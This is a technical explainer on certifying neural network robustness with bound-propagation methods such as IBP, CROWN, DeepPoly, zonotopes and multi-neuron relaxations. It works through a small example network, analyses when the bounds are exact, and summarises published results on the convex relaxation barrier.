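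On the example network, the procedure starts with both slopes at 1 and a lower bound of −2. The bound is minus twice the larger slope, so lowering only one slope would not change it. The formula is symmetric in the two slopes, so each gradient step lowers both by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, the first step takes both slopes to 0.5 and the bound to −1, and the second takes both slopes to 0 and the bound to 0. In larger networks, the bound is a more complicated, non-convex function of the slopes, and the steps may not reach the best ones. The bound is still valid, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound line, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

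The slopes of the lower lines can also affect an upper bound, because the upper bound uses the lower line wherever a coefficient is negative. The slopes that give the best lower bound often differ from those that give the best upper bound, so programs optimise them separately. In the example network both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound stays at 3 whatever the slopes, because of a limit in the triangle relaxation itself.

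Optimising the slopes multiplies the computation, because every step repeats the back-substitution. Bounding the hidden layers adds more slopes to optimise, because the program can use a different set for each layer it bounds. Despite this, α-CROWN underlies the two verifiers that ranked highest in the 2024 and 2025 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. One of them, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with splitting a query into cases.

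### Zonotopes, the forward version

Zonotope methods also enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines, but they work forwards from the input and never substitute back. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr et al., 2018) presents the main example, DeepZ. It uses affine arithmetic, storing each neuron as a formula with noise terms that other neurons share.

The two lines have to be parallel, because the program represents a ReLU as one slope λ plus an error of constant size. Together with the limits l and u they form a parallelogram. Singh and colleagues look for the slope that makes its area smallest. If λ is less than u/(u − l), the point (u, u) determines how high the upper line has to be, and the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. If λ is greater, the point (l, 0) determines the height, and the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The best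 slope is therefore λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. The new formula for the neuron is

a = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

and ε_new is a fresh noise term between −1 and 1.

On the example network, the inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, and both λ and μ are 0.5. The hidden neurons become

a1 = 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3,
a2 = 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4.

Their sum is y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which lies between −1 and 3. As in back-substitution, ε2 cancels and the upper bound is 3 instead of IBP's 4. The lower bound is worse than IBP's because the lower line 0.5z allows a neuron's output to be as low as −1 when z is −2.

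| Method | Bounds on y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0, 2] | 2 |
| DeepPoly, or α-CROWN | [0, 3] | 3 |
| IBP | [0, 4] | 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] | 4 |
| CROWN with its tie rule | [−2, 3] | 5 |

The zonotope's interval is as wide as IBP's, but it can prove a query such as "y ≤ 3.5", which IBP cannot. A program that computes both intervals can intersect them to get [0, 3].

Working forwards makes every hidden neuron's bounds available as soon as the program reaches that neuron. But each unstable ReLU adds a noise term that all later layers may have to include. If nearly every neuron is unstable, a neuron deep in the network has as many coefficients as there are neurons before it, and the total work is again on the order of m²n³. Singh and colleagues report that, at ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved robustness for 97 per cent of the test cases on a convolutional digit classifier with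 88,500 hidden neurons, taking an average of 133 seconds per case.

If the lower and upper lines around each ReLU are parallel, working forwards or backwards gives the same output bounds, provided the hidden-layer bounds are the same. If the lines have different slopes, working backwards usually gives tighter bounds. Xu and colleagues show this on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Their forward method gives every neuron one lower and one upper formula in terms of the inputs, without noise terms. It bounds the output between −56 and 24.3. Back-substitution with the same lines around the ReLUs gives −42 to 24.3, and IBP gives −56 to 32.

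The difference at the lower end comes from a neuron that affects the output by two routes. In the lower bound, the neuron has a coefficient of −3.5 on one route and 2 on the other. Back-substitution sums these to get −1.5 and then uses the upper line once. The forward method has already fixed a separate formula for each route, so its bound combines a high value of the neuron on the first route with a low value on the second, which is the dependency problem again.

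### From chains of layers to computation graphs

Modern networks are rarely simple chains of layers. A residual network, for example, adds a block's input to its output. Early programs needed a new derivation and new code for each such design. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a general library, auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for ordinary models written in PyTorch, a common neural network framework, without further programming.

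The library represents the network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition or ReLU. Each type of operation has a rule that takes the coefficients on its output and returns coefficients on its inputs plus a constant. The library starts at the final output with a coefficient of 1 and works backwards through the graph, applying the rule for each node. This resembles backpropagation, but it passes back the coefficients of a sound bound instead of gradients.

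If a block's input reaches the output both through the block and around it, the two paths contribute separate coefficients. The program has to add them before it goes further back, so that it chooses a line according to the sign of the total. To get this order right, auto_LiRPA keeps a count for each node of the later operations not yet processed, and it processes the node only when the count reaches zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a sound formula in the graph's inputs alone. These inputs can include the network's weights, so the same code can bound the effect of small changes to them.

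Xu and colleagues tested the library on two classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, both trained without regard to robustness. One was a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which needs additional relaxations for products and for the softmax function. It classified 82 per cent of the test sentences correctly. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, IBP certified only 0.6 per cent of the sentences, while linear bounds certified 65 per cent. With up to six replacements, linear bounds still certified 39 per cent. The other classifier was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and linear bounds certified no sentences for it. So the advantage over IBP depends heavily on the architecture, even for the same task.

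LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a newer library, in C++ so that verifiers in languages other than Python can use α-CROWN without starting Python. Luna runs IBP to find the stable neurons and uses back-substitution only for the unstable ones, because tighter bounds on a stable neuron would not improve the result.

The gradient steps are chosen only to tighten the output bound, and they can loosen the bounds on hidden neurons. Luna therefore also stores the tightest bounds found so far for each hidden neuron and never uses a looser one. Replacing a loose bound with the stored one would normally make the gradient zero for the slopes that produced the loose bound, and those slopes would stop changing. Luna avoids this by computing the gradient as if the replacement had not happened.

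LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 benchmark sets in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025. Both libraries took 20 optimisation steps and had 300 seconds per case. On ordinary processors, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 cases and auto_LiRPA for 1,887, whether or not the bounds were tight enough to settle the query. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and looser on two, by at most 0.22 per cent. The largest gain was on a set of networks that approximate controllers, where Luna's bounds were about 10 per cent narrower. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences partly to their design choices, but they do not report what happens when one of these is switched off.

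Luna was faster on average on all 11 sets, but auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8 seconds to start, compared with 0.5 seconds for Luna, and the reported times appear to include this. On most sets, the difference in start-up time is nearly as large as Luna's lead, or larger. Luna's lead is much larger than that difference on only two sets. One consists of convolutional image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137 seconds on the cases that both finished. The other contains some very wide networks, and there Luna averaged 19 seconds and auto_LiRPA 45 seconds. On graphics processors, both libraries finished every case, and Luna was between 1.5 and 4 times as fast.

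## When is the composed bound exact?

A composed bound is exact if it equals the true minimum or maximum over the input region. Interval bounds (IBP) are exact on some networks under a condition on the signs of the weights, and linear bounds are exact on some networks under a condition on the unstable neurons' pre-activations at the worst-case input.

### Signs along the paths

For two linear layers with no ReLU between them, the smallest correct output box has radius |W2W1|ε and the IBP box has radius |W2||W1|ε, where ε is the list of input radii. With one input and one output, each hidden neuron provides a path between them, whose weight is the product of the two weights along it. The smallest correct radius depends on the absolute value of the sum of these products, and the IBP radius on the sum of their absolute values. The two radii are equal unless some products are positive and others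 negative.

Mao and colleagues turn this into an exact criterion. IBP gives the smallest box for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the weight products along all hidden paths between them share a sign (zero counts as either sign). They call such a network propagation invariant. Each input contributes at least as much to the IBP radius as to the true radius, so no input can offset another's excess. Therefore, if IBP is exact on one box in which every input varies, it is exact on all boxes.

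Without its ReLUs, the example network is y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), and it has four paths.

| Path | Product of the weights |
|---|---|
| x1 to z1 to y | 1 |
| x1 to z2 to y | 1 |
| x2 to z1 to y | 1 |
| x2 to z2 to y | −1 |

The two paths from x1 have the same sign, but the paths from x2 through z1 and z2 have opposite signs. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the true radius is 2 and the IBP radius is 4. If z2 were x1 + x2 instead, the output would be 2·x1 + 2·x2, and both radii would be 4.

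A network with no negative weights meets the condition, and IBP stays exact for it even with ReLUs. Raising an input never lowers any neuron, so the output is largest when every input is at its upper bound and smallest when every input is at its lower bound. IBP computes each layer's upper bounds from only the previous layer's upper bounds, and its lower bounds from only the previous layer's lower bounds. This is the same calculation as running the network on those two corners of the box, so the result is exact whether or not any neurons are unstable.

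*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) extends this idea to networks that are not monotone by writing the network as a difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two nondecreasing functions. The value of Φ₊ at the top corner minus the value of Φ₋ at the bottom corner is an upper bound, and swapping the corners gives a lower bound. Some choice of the two functions always gives the narrowest interval this technique allows, but that interval can still be wider than the true range. For |x| with x in [−1, 1], the narrowest interval has width 2, while the true range [0, 1] has width 1.

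Non-negative weights are sufficient for exact intervals but not necessary. An example is the network z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2 − x1 and y = z1 − z2. Three of its six weights are negative, but the weights along each path from x1 multiply to 1, and those along each path from x2 multiply to −1. The output is 2·x1 − 2·x2, and IBP gives its exact range, [−4, 4].

The condition is still very restrictive. Suppose W2W1 is a d × d matrix, and none of its entries or the network's weights is zero. For any two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, four paths connect the inputs to the outputs through that neuron. Multiplying the weights along each path gives four path products, and multiplying these together uses each of the four weights twice, so the result is positive. If the network is propagation invariant, each path product has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W2W1, so the product of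 those four entries is also positive and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

The signs in the first row and first column therefore determine all the others, one block of four at a time. The row and column share an entry, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. In a linear classifier of this kind, changing a single input must either always move a given pair of class scores in the same direction or always move them in opposite directions. For example, if brightening one pixel raises the scores for both 3 and 8, brightening another can't raise the score for 3 and lower the score for 8.

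The first layer of the example network has a forbidden sign pattern, because its outputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have three positive coefficients and one negative one. No pair of linear layers without zero weights can compute both outputs and have exact IBP bounds. Zero weights loosen this restriction by removing paths. If each output depends on only one hidden neuron, there is only one path from each input to each output, so no paths can conflict in sign.

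### Measuring the distance from exactness

Few useful networks meet the sign condition, so Mao and colleagues also measure how close a network comes to it. Their measure, tightness, is the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the IBP box, calculated for each output. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are almost useless. The example network has a tightness of 2/4 = 0.5, with or without its ReLUs.

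If IBP has a tightness of 1 on the differences between class scores, it computes their exact ranges, which are enough to decide robustness.

With ReLUs, finding the smallest box is generally as hard as verification. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness around one input, assuming that no pre-activation is exactly zero there. In a small enough box around this input, every neuron stays either active or inactive, so the network is affine. They remove the inactive neurons and compare the two radii for the remaining weights, using the same ε for every input coordinate. This requires only matrix products.

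Local tightness varies across the input region. At the input (0.75, 0), both neurons of the example network are active, and the local tightness is 0.5. At (0, 0.5), the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The network is then y = x1 + x2, with one path from each input, so the local tightness is 1. This matches the actual tightness for ε up to 0.25. At ε = 0.5, both neurons are unstable. The true range of y is then [0, 1.5] and IBP gives [0, 2], so the actual tightness is 0.75.

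These errors were small in tests on trained networks. Only about 1 per cent of neurons are unstable in the networks and under the perturbations that researchers usually study. Mao and colleagues used an exact solver to compute the true tightness of a small three-layer convolutional digit classifier. The local value was off by at most about 0.5 per cent for ε up to 0.05, and by 2.2 per cent at ε = 0.1. On small colour photographs, the local value overestimated the tightness of a network trained with IBP by about 1.2 per cent. The approximation is good enough for comparing networks, but it cannot replace a sound bound in a proof.

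### Tightness at random initialisation

Before training, a network's weights are random, so the paths between almost any input and output have different signs. Mao and colleagues calculate how this affects the composed bound for two linear layers whose weights are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero. With n hidden neurons, n paths connect each input to each output.

The IBP radius adds up the absolute values of n path products. If the weights have standard deviation 1, each of these averages 2/π, so the total is 2n/π. The true radius depends on the sum with signs included, where positive and negative products largely cancel. As in a random walk, the typical size of such a sum grows only with √n, and for large n it is about √(2n/π). Dividing the second result by the first gives a tightness of about

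√(π/(2n)).

| Hidden neurons | Tightness | Width of the IBP box relative to the smallest box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 0.125 | 8 times |
| 500 | 0.056 | 18 times |

These figures compare the average widths of the two boxes, which is slightly different from averaging the tightness of many random networks. The size of the weights has no effect on the figures because it scales both boxes equally, so an initialisation that stops the IBP boxes from growing with depth does not make them any tighter.

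ReLUs improve the local tightness slightly. At a given input, about half of the hidden neurons are inactive, which leaves half as many paths. Replacing n with n/2 in the formula makes the tightness √2 times larger, or about 0.08 for 500 neurons. Mao and colleagues prove the √2 factor for wide two-layer networks. In simulations, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with √2 ≈ 1.414.

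Tightness falls faster with depth than with width. For L linear layers, the proof groups the layers into pairs and applies the two-layer result to each pair. The tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down to a whole number). With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, this gives at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP box is on average at least 5,700 times too wide. The actual tightness is lower, because the proof doesn't account for cancellation between one pair and the next. The exponential growth of this excess width with depth agrees with the theorem Krukowski and colleagues proved for random orthogonal layers. Mao and colleagues also measured the local tightness of untrained convolutional ReLU networks, and found the same slow decline with width and exponential decline with depth. Training with IBP bounds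 in the loss can raise tightness considerably.

### Where the relaxation lines touch the ReLU

Linear bounds do not depend on path signs in the same way, because they combine the coefficients before taking absolute values. If every neuron is stable and the program's bounds are tight enough to show it, back-substitution produces the network's own affine formula, so the final bound is exact. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains this geometrically. Once the sign of a pre-activation is known, the triangle around the ReLU collapses onto the ReLU itself.

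Unstable neurons do not always make the bound inexact. To see when they do, suppose the program computes an upper bound by back-substitution and arrives at a linear formula F(x), while the network's real output is f(x). At each unstable ReLU, the program replaces the neuron's output with a line above or below it. Let λ be the neuron's coefficient at that step. For any particular input x, the replacement raises the computed value by |λ| times the vertical distance between the line and the ReLU, measured at the neuron's real pre-activation. Affine layers and stable ReLUs add no error. Adding up all the replacements gives

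F(x) − f(x) = sum over unstable neurons of |λ| · gap(z),

where z is the neuron's pre-activation for the input x. No term in this sum can be negative.

The final bound B is the largest value of F over the input region. It is exact if and only if some input that maximises F also puts every unstable neuron with a nonzero coefficient at a point where its line touches the ReLU, making its gap zero. If x* is such an input, then f(x*) = F(x*) = B, so the network reaches the bound. Conversely, suppose the network reaches B at some input. Since F is at least f and cannot exceed B, F also equals B there, and every term in the sum is zero. The same argument works for lower bounds, with a minimising input.

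For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, the points of contact are as follows.

| Line used | Touches the ReLU at |
|---|---|
| Upper line | z = l or z = u |
| Lower line with slope 0 | every z up to 0 |
| Lower line with slope 1 | every z from 0 upwards |
| Lower line with a slope in between | z = 0 |

Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) proved in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that contact at these points is sufficient for both CROWN and Fast-Lin. The table also shows that loose hidden-layer bounds can make an exact result impossible. If the true pre-activation never reaches the computed l or u, the neuron's output never meets its upper line, and any bound that uses this line with a nonzero coefficient is too loose.

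### The missing contact in the example network

In the example network, CROWN and DeepPoly both bound y from above by F(x) = x1 + 2, whose maximum is 3. Both hidden neurons have coefficient 1 and use the upper line 0.5z + 1, which touches the ReLU only at z = −2 and z = 2. F reaches its maximum everywhere on the edge x1 = 1 of the input square, where z1 = 1 + x2 and z2 = 1 − x2. On that edge, the first neuron touches its line only at x2 = 1 and the second only at x2 = −1, so no input gives y = 3 and the bound is not exact.

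At any pre-activation z between −2 and 2, the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is 1 − |z|/2. The table gives this gap at three points on the edge.

| Input | z1 | Gap at first neuron | z2 | Gap at second neuron | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The losses at the two neurons add up to (1 − x2)/2 + (1 + x2)/2 = 1 everywhere on the edge, which is the difference between the computed bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2. Moving along the edge only shifts the loss from one neuron to the other. No other choice of sound lines would tighten the bound, and every method that relaxes each ReLU separately has the same limit.

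The contact criterion also explains why the upper bound of 2 on d = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is exact, even though the same two neurons are unstable. The bound's formula, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, is largest at (1, 1). At that point z1 = 2 and z2 = 0, so the first neuron's upper line and the second neuron's lower line, which has slope 0, both touch the ReLU. Any lower-line slope from 0 to 0.5 gives the same bound. With a slope of 1, the formula becomes −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at (−1, 1), where neither line touches the ReLU.

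Zhu and colleagues give another example, a classifier that computes x2 − |x1| using two neurons, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), for |x1|. For the input (0.1, 0.42) and ε = 0.2, x1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so both neurons are unstable. The lowest output occurs at x1 = 0.3, where the first neuron is at the top of its range and the second is at the bottom. Both upper lines meet their ReLU functions there, so the linear lower bound of −0.08 is exact, while IBP gives −0.18. Both neurons depend only on x1, so they reach their endpoints together. In the example network, by contrast, the pre-activations depend on both x1 and x2, and no input in the square takes both pre-activations to an endpoint.

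A program can test for contact with one ordinary pass through the network. Zhu and colleagues run the maximising input through the real network and compare the output with the bound. The true maximum must lie between these two numbers, so if they are equal, the bound is exact. In the example network, the input (1, 0) gives y = 2 and the bound is 3, so the true maximum is between 2 and 3.

### Closer lines and looser bounds

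The formula for F(x) − f(x) also explains why a relaxation that looks better for each neuron can give a worse final bound. The smallest-area rule weights all pre-activations equally, but the loss depends on the gaps at the input that maximises F.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with the same first layer and input square as the example network, but with sigmoids instead of ReLUs. To prove that the network always chooses the same label, the verifier must show that a certain difference of scores stays above zero. Lines chosen to minimise the area between them bound this difference between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of each pre-activation interval enclose a much larger area, but they bound the difference between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves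 the property. At z = 2, the tangent meets the sigmoid exactly, while the area-minimising line is about 0.05 above it.

They also compared three existing verifiers, each with its own rule for choosing lines, on 20 image classifiers. One verifier proved the largest average ε on 13 networks and another on the remaining 7, usually by very small margins. Finding the best lines for a whole network is hard in general, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that if the weights are non-negative, choosing lines neuron by neuron can give the network's tightest linear bound. That bound may still not be exact. Where they could prove their lines were the tightest, their tool certified perturbations up to 251 per cent larger than the other verifiers did.

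IBP can also be exact on a network where linear bounds are not. For ReLU(x1 + x2) on the input square, IBP gives the exact range [0, 2], while bounding the ReLU between parallel lines gives [−1, 2]. The lower bound is loose because, with z = x1 + x2, the lower line reaches its minimum at z = −2 but touches the ReLU only at z = 0. Tang shows that parallel lines always give an exact upper bound for a single ReLU applied to the inputs, since some input maximizes the pre-activation.

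Tang also gives a limit on the total loss from using parallel lines in deeper networks. The two lines around a ReLU are −ul/(u − l) apart, and the loss is at most the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient. In the example network, this limit is 2, while the actual loss on the upper bound is 1. Anderson and colleagues prove a similar limit, also with one term per neuron, for the triangle relaxation of a network with one hidden layer.

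The coefficients in such a sum determine how an error in an early layer affects the output. Tang considers networks with d neurons per layer, no bias terms, and the same positive weight w everywhere. Every pre-activation after the first layer is non-negative, so those neurons are stable and add no error. But each later layer multiplies the first layer's error by d·w. With 100 neurons per layer, a weight of 0.001 shrinks the error to a tenth at every layer, and a weight of 0.1 makes it ten times larger. The true output range changes by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same, but a larger absolute error is more likely to push the bound past a fixed limit in a query.

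In these networks, a program can avoid the error altogether by using IBP for the first layer and stopping the back-substitution there. Tang proves that substituting all the way back to the input can give a lower bound that is worse by any amount.

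## Can a better relaxation of each layer close the gap?

On the example network, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove an upper bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. CROWN and DeepPoly also take shortcuts, such as keeping a single lower line per neuron, which can loosen bounds further on larger networks. Removing only the shortcuts helped little. Relaxations that use more information about each layer help much more, but they also have a limit.

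### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how much the shortcuts loosen the bounds by solving the triangle relaxation exactly. They solved linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron, using all three sides of the triangles in the earlier layers, and then did the same for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. No method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time, each from its own pre-activation interval, can give tighter bounds than these. They also proved that verifiers based on Lagrangian duality, which look quite different, have the same limit.

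The table gives some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column shows the share of test images that the network misclassifies after an attack within ε. The other columns show the share for which each method could not prove robustness, so the true error lies between the attack figure and the smallest of the other figures.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Triangles, solved exactly | Fast linear bounds |
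|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20% | 49% | 66% | 76% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16% | 34% | 62% | 71% |
| With linear bounds in the loss | 0.1 | 13% | 14% | 17% | 18% |

In the first row, the gap between the attack and the fast method is 55 percentage points, and solving the triangles exactly closes only 10 of them. Weak attacks could explain some of the remaining gap, but not all of it. In the second row, the exact solver proved 27 percentage points more of the test images robust than the triangles did, even though it often ran out of time. Only the network trained with linear bounds has a small gap.

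Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε they could certify, using ten images from each dataset. On digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. On classifiers of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### Using a neuron's own inputs

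The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation z alone. But z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the verifier has bounds on each. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) worked out the smallest convex set that contains a neuron's output and all its inputs jointly, when the inputs range over a box.

The first neuron of the example network is a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and its triangle gives the upper bound 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1. The new set gives two upper bounds instead:

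a1 ≤ 1 + x1,
a1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The second holds because x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, and because 1 + x2 is never negative. The triangle's bound is the average of these two, so the smaller of them is always at least as tight. At the input (1, 0), for example, the triangle allows a1 to be 1.5, while 1 + x2 gives the true value of 1. In the same way, the second neuron satisfies a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives

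y = a1 + a2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact.

For a general neuron, suppose first that every weight is positive and each input xi lies in [Li, Ui]. Choose a set I of inputs and one further input h. Let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lower ends and all the others are at their upper ends. If ℓ(I) is at least zero, but moving h to its lower end as well would make it negative, then

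ReLU(w · x + b) ≤ sum over i in I of wi(xi − Li) + ℓ(I)·(xh − Lh)/(Uh − Lh).

For an input with a negative weight, the two ends of the interval swap roles. In the example, taking I = {x2} and h = x1 gives ℓ(I) = 0 and the bound 1 + x2.

A neuron with two inputs has at most two such bounds, but one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10^30. A program doesn't have to list them, because it can quickly find the tightest one at a given point. It sorts the inputs by how far each is from its lower end, as a fraction of its interval, and adds them to I in that order. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative becomes h.

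Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. One runs ordinary back-substitution, finds a point where the relaxed network reaches the computed bound, replaces the upper lines that are too loose at that point, and repeats the back-substitution. The other adds the new bounds to the linear program for the triangles. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified on three digit classifiers, and its average time per image.

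| Network | DeepPoly | Back-substitution with new bounds | Triangles only | Triangles with new bounds | Images that resisted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 259 (6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| Large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |

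On six of the seven networks tested, back-substitution with the new bounds verified more images than solving the triangle relaxation exactly did, and took less time. The 2019 barrier therefore applied only to relaxations that ignore a neuron's separate inputs. A large gap remained on the nine-layer network, where 383 images were neither successfully attacked nor verified. One reason is that in deeper layers a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, and a box treats them as independent.

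### Bounding several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several ReLUs jointly. In the example network, the pairs (a1, a2) that the hidden layer can produce fill a triangle whose slanted side is a1 + a2 = 2, so bounding the two neurons jointly gives a bound of exactly 2.

Relaxing a layer's neurons jointly can improve the bound only if the verifier uses constraints that link the pre-activations. Salman and colleagues proved that if the pre-activations range over a box, the smallest convex set around a whole ReLU layer is given by the neurons' separate triangles alone. With only the intervals [−2, 2] for z1 and z2, a joint relaxation would therefore again give 3. The better bound comes from the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which contains all the pairs that the first layer can produce.

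Joint constraints take a lot of computation, so practical methods apply them to small groups of neurons. One such method, kPoly, verified 441 images on the six-layer network in the table, compared with 429 for the triangles with the new bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less computation. It uses a heuristic to pick a small subset of neurons, computes joint bounds for those and relaxes the rest separately.

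### A limit on every layerwise relaxation

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could treat all the neurons in a layer jointly. Given a convex set of inputs to the layer, it would compute the convex hull of all the layer's input-output pairs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. No layerwise relaxation can be tighter. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even this method's bounds can be arbitrarily loose.

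They split a network into a first part f1 and a second part f2. Any convex set that contains all the outputs of f1 also contains their convex hull. The constraints on later layers must be sound for every point in that set, so they cannot exclude any of them. The final upper bound is therefore at least the maximum of f2 over the convex hull, even if f1 never produces the point where f2 reaches that maximum.

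A small case is the network

y = min(ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), with x in [−1, 1].

Let u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(−x). The network computes y = u2 − ReLU(u2 − u1), which is the minimum of u1 and u2. At least one of them is always zero, so y is always 0. The pairs (u1, u2) lie on two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Their convex hull is the triangle between these segments, which contains the point (0.5, 0.5), where the minimum is 0.5. No layerwise relaxation can therefore prove an upper bound below 0.5, and the ideal one gives exactly 0.5. If the last layer multiplies the output by 1,000, the network still always returns 0, but the best upper bound a layerwise relaxation can prove is 500.

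The first-layer outputs of the example network have a hull of the same shape, but they fill it completely, so taking the hull adds no points. Even when the outputs form a non-convex set, taking the hull loses no precision if the rest of the network is affine, because an affine function has the same maximum over a set and its hull. The ideal relaxation is therefore exact on every network with one hidden layer. For it to lose precision, the network needs another nonlinear layer that reaches its extreme value only at points that the hull added.

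Mao and colleagues found that for every convex input region with more than one point, and every error T, there is a network on which the ideal relaxation is wrong by at least T. No layerwise relaxation can therefore be exact on every network. The result does not measure how often such errors occur on trained networks.

The next idea is to relax several consecutive layers jointly. Relaxing the entire network at once is exact, but as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues showed that covering any smaller fixed share of the layers, even 99 per cent, is not enough to close the gap. Their proof separates f1 and f2 with extra layers that copy their inputs. In the small network above, u1 and u2 are never negative, so a ReLU passes them on unchanged. With enough copying layers, no group of consecutive layers relaxed together includes both f1 and f2, and the error is again 0.5. They also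 proved similar limits for networks with sigmoid or tanh functions.

### Rewriting the network or dividing its inputs

Mao and colleagues also give two ways to make the ideal layerwise relaxation exact. The first is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes on the input region. If the true outputs range from m to M, one can add layers that raise any value below m to m and lower any value above M to M. These layers never change a real output, but they remove the values outside that range that the relaxation would otherwise allow. This isn't useful as an algorithm, because it requires the exact bounds in advance, but it shows that the looseness depends on how a network computes its function. The network in the small example always outputs zero on its input region, and a network that just returned zero would be trivial to bound.

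Sometimes we can find a useful rewriting without knowing the answer in advance. The maximum of two numbers in [0, 1] can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which uses x2 as well as the pre-activation, gives the exact bound of 1. A network can compute the maximum of more numbers by repeating this step, as in max(max(x1, x2), x3). Mao and colleagues proved that the bounds remain exact. Each step needs a joint constraint on only one ReLU output.

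The second remedy is to split the input region into convex pieces so that every layer's outputs on each piece also form a convex set. For the small network, two pieces are enough. If x is between 0 and 1, the pairs (u1, u2) lie on a single segment where u2 = 0, and the upper bound is 0. If x is between −1 and 0, the pairs also lie on a single segment, and the upper bound is again 0.

A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of pieces needed. With the triangle relaxation, a program can in general be sure that a bound is exact only once every neuron is stable. For the example network, the program must therefore separate all four combinations of signs, whereas the ideal layerwise relaxation is exact on the full square. Mao and colleagues proved that, with these stopping rules, the ideal relaxation never needs more pieces than DeepPoly in the worst case, and needs exponentially fewer in one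 family of networks. But each piece takes far longer to bound with the ideal relaxation, so the total running time may not be shorter.

### Which functions have networks with exact bounds?

Rewriting a network can tighten its bounds, so one can ask which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. In 2022, Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on every interval. The two results are compatible because the first allows an error of δ and the second requires exact bounds.

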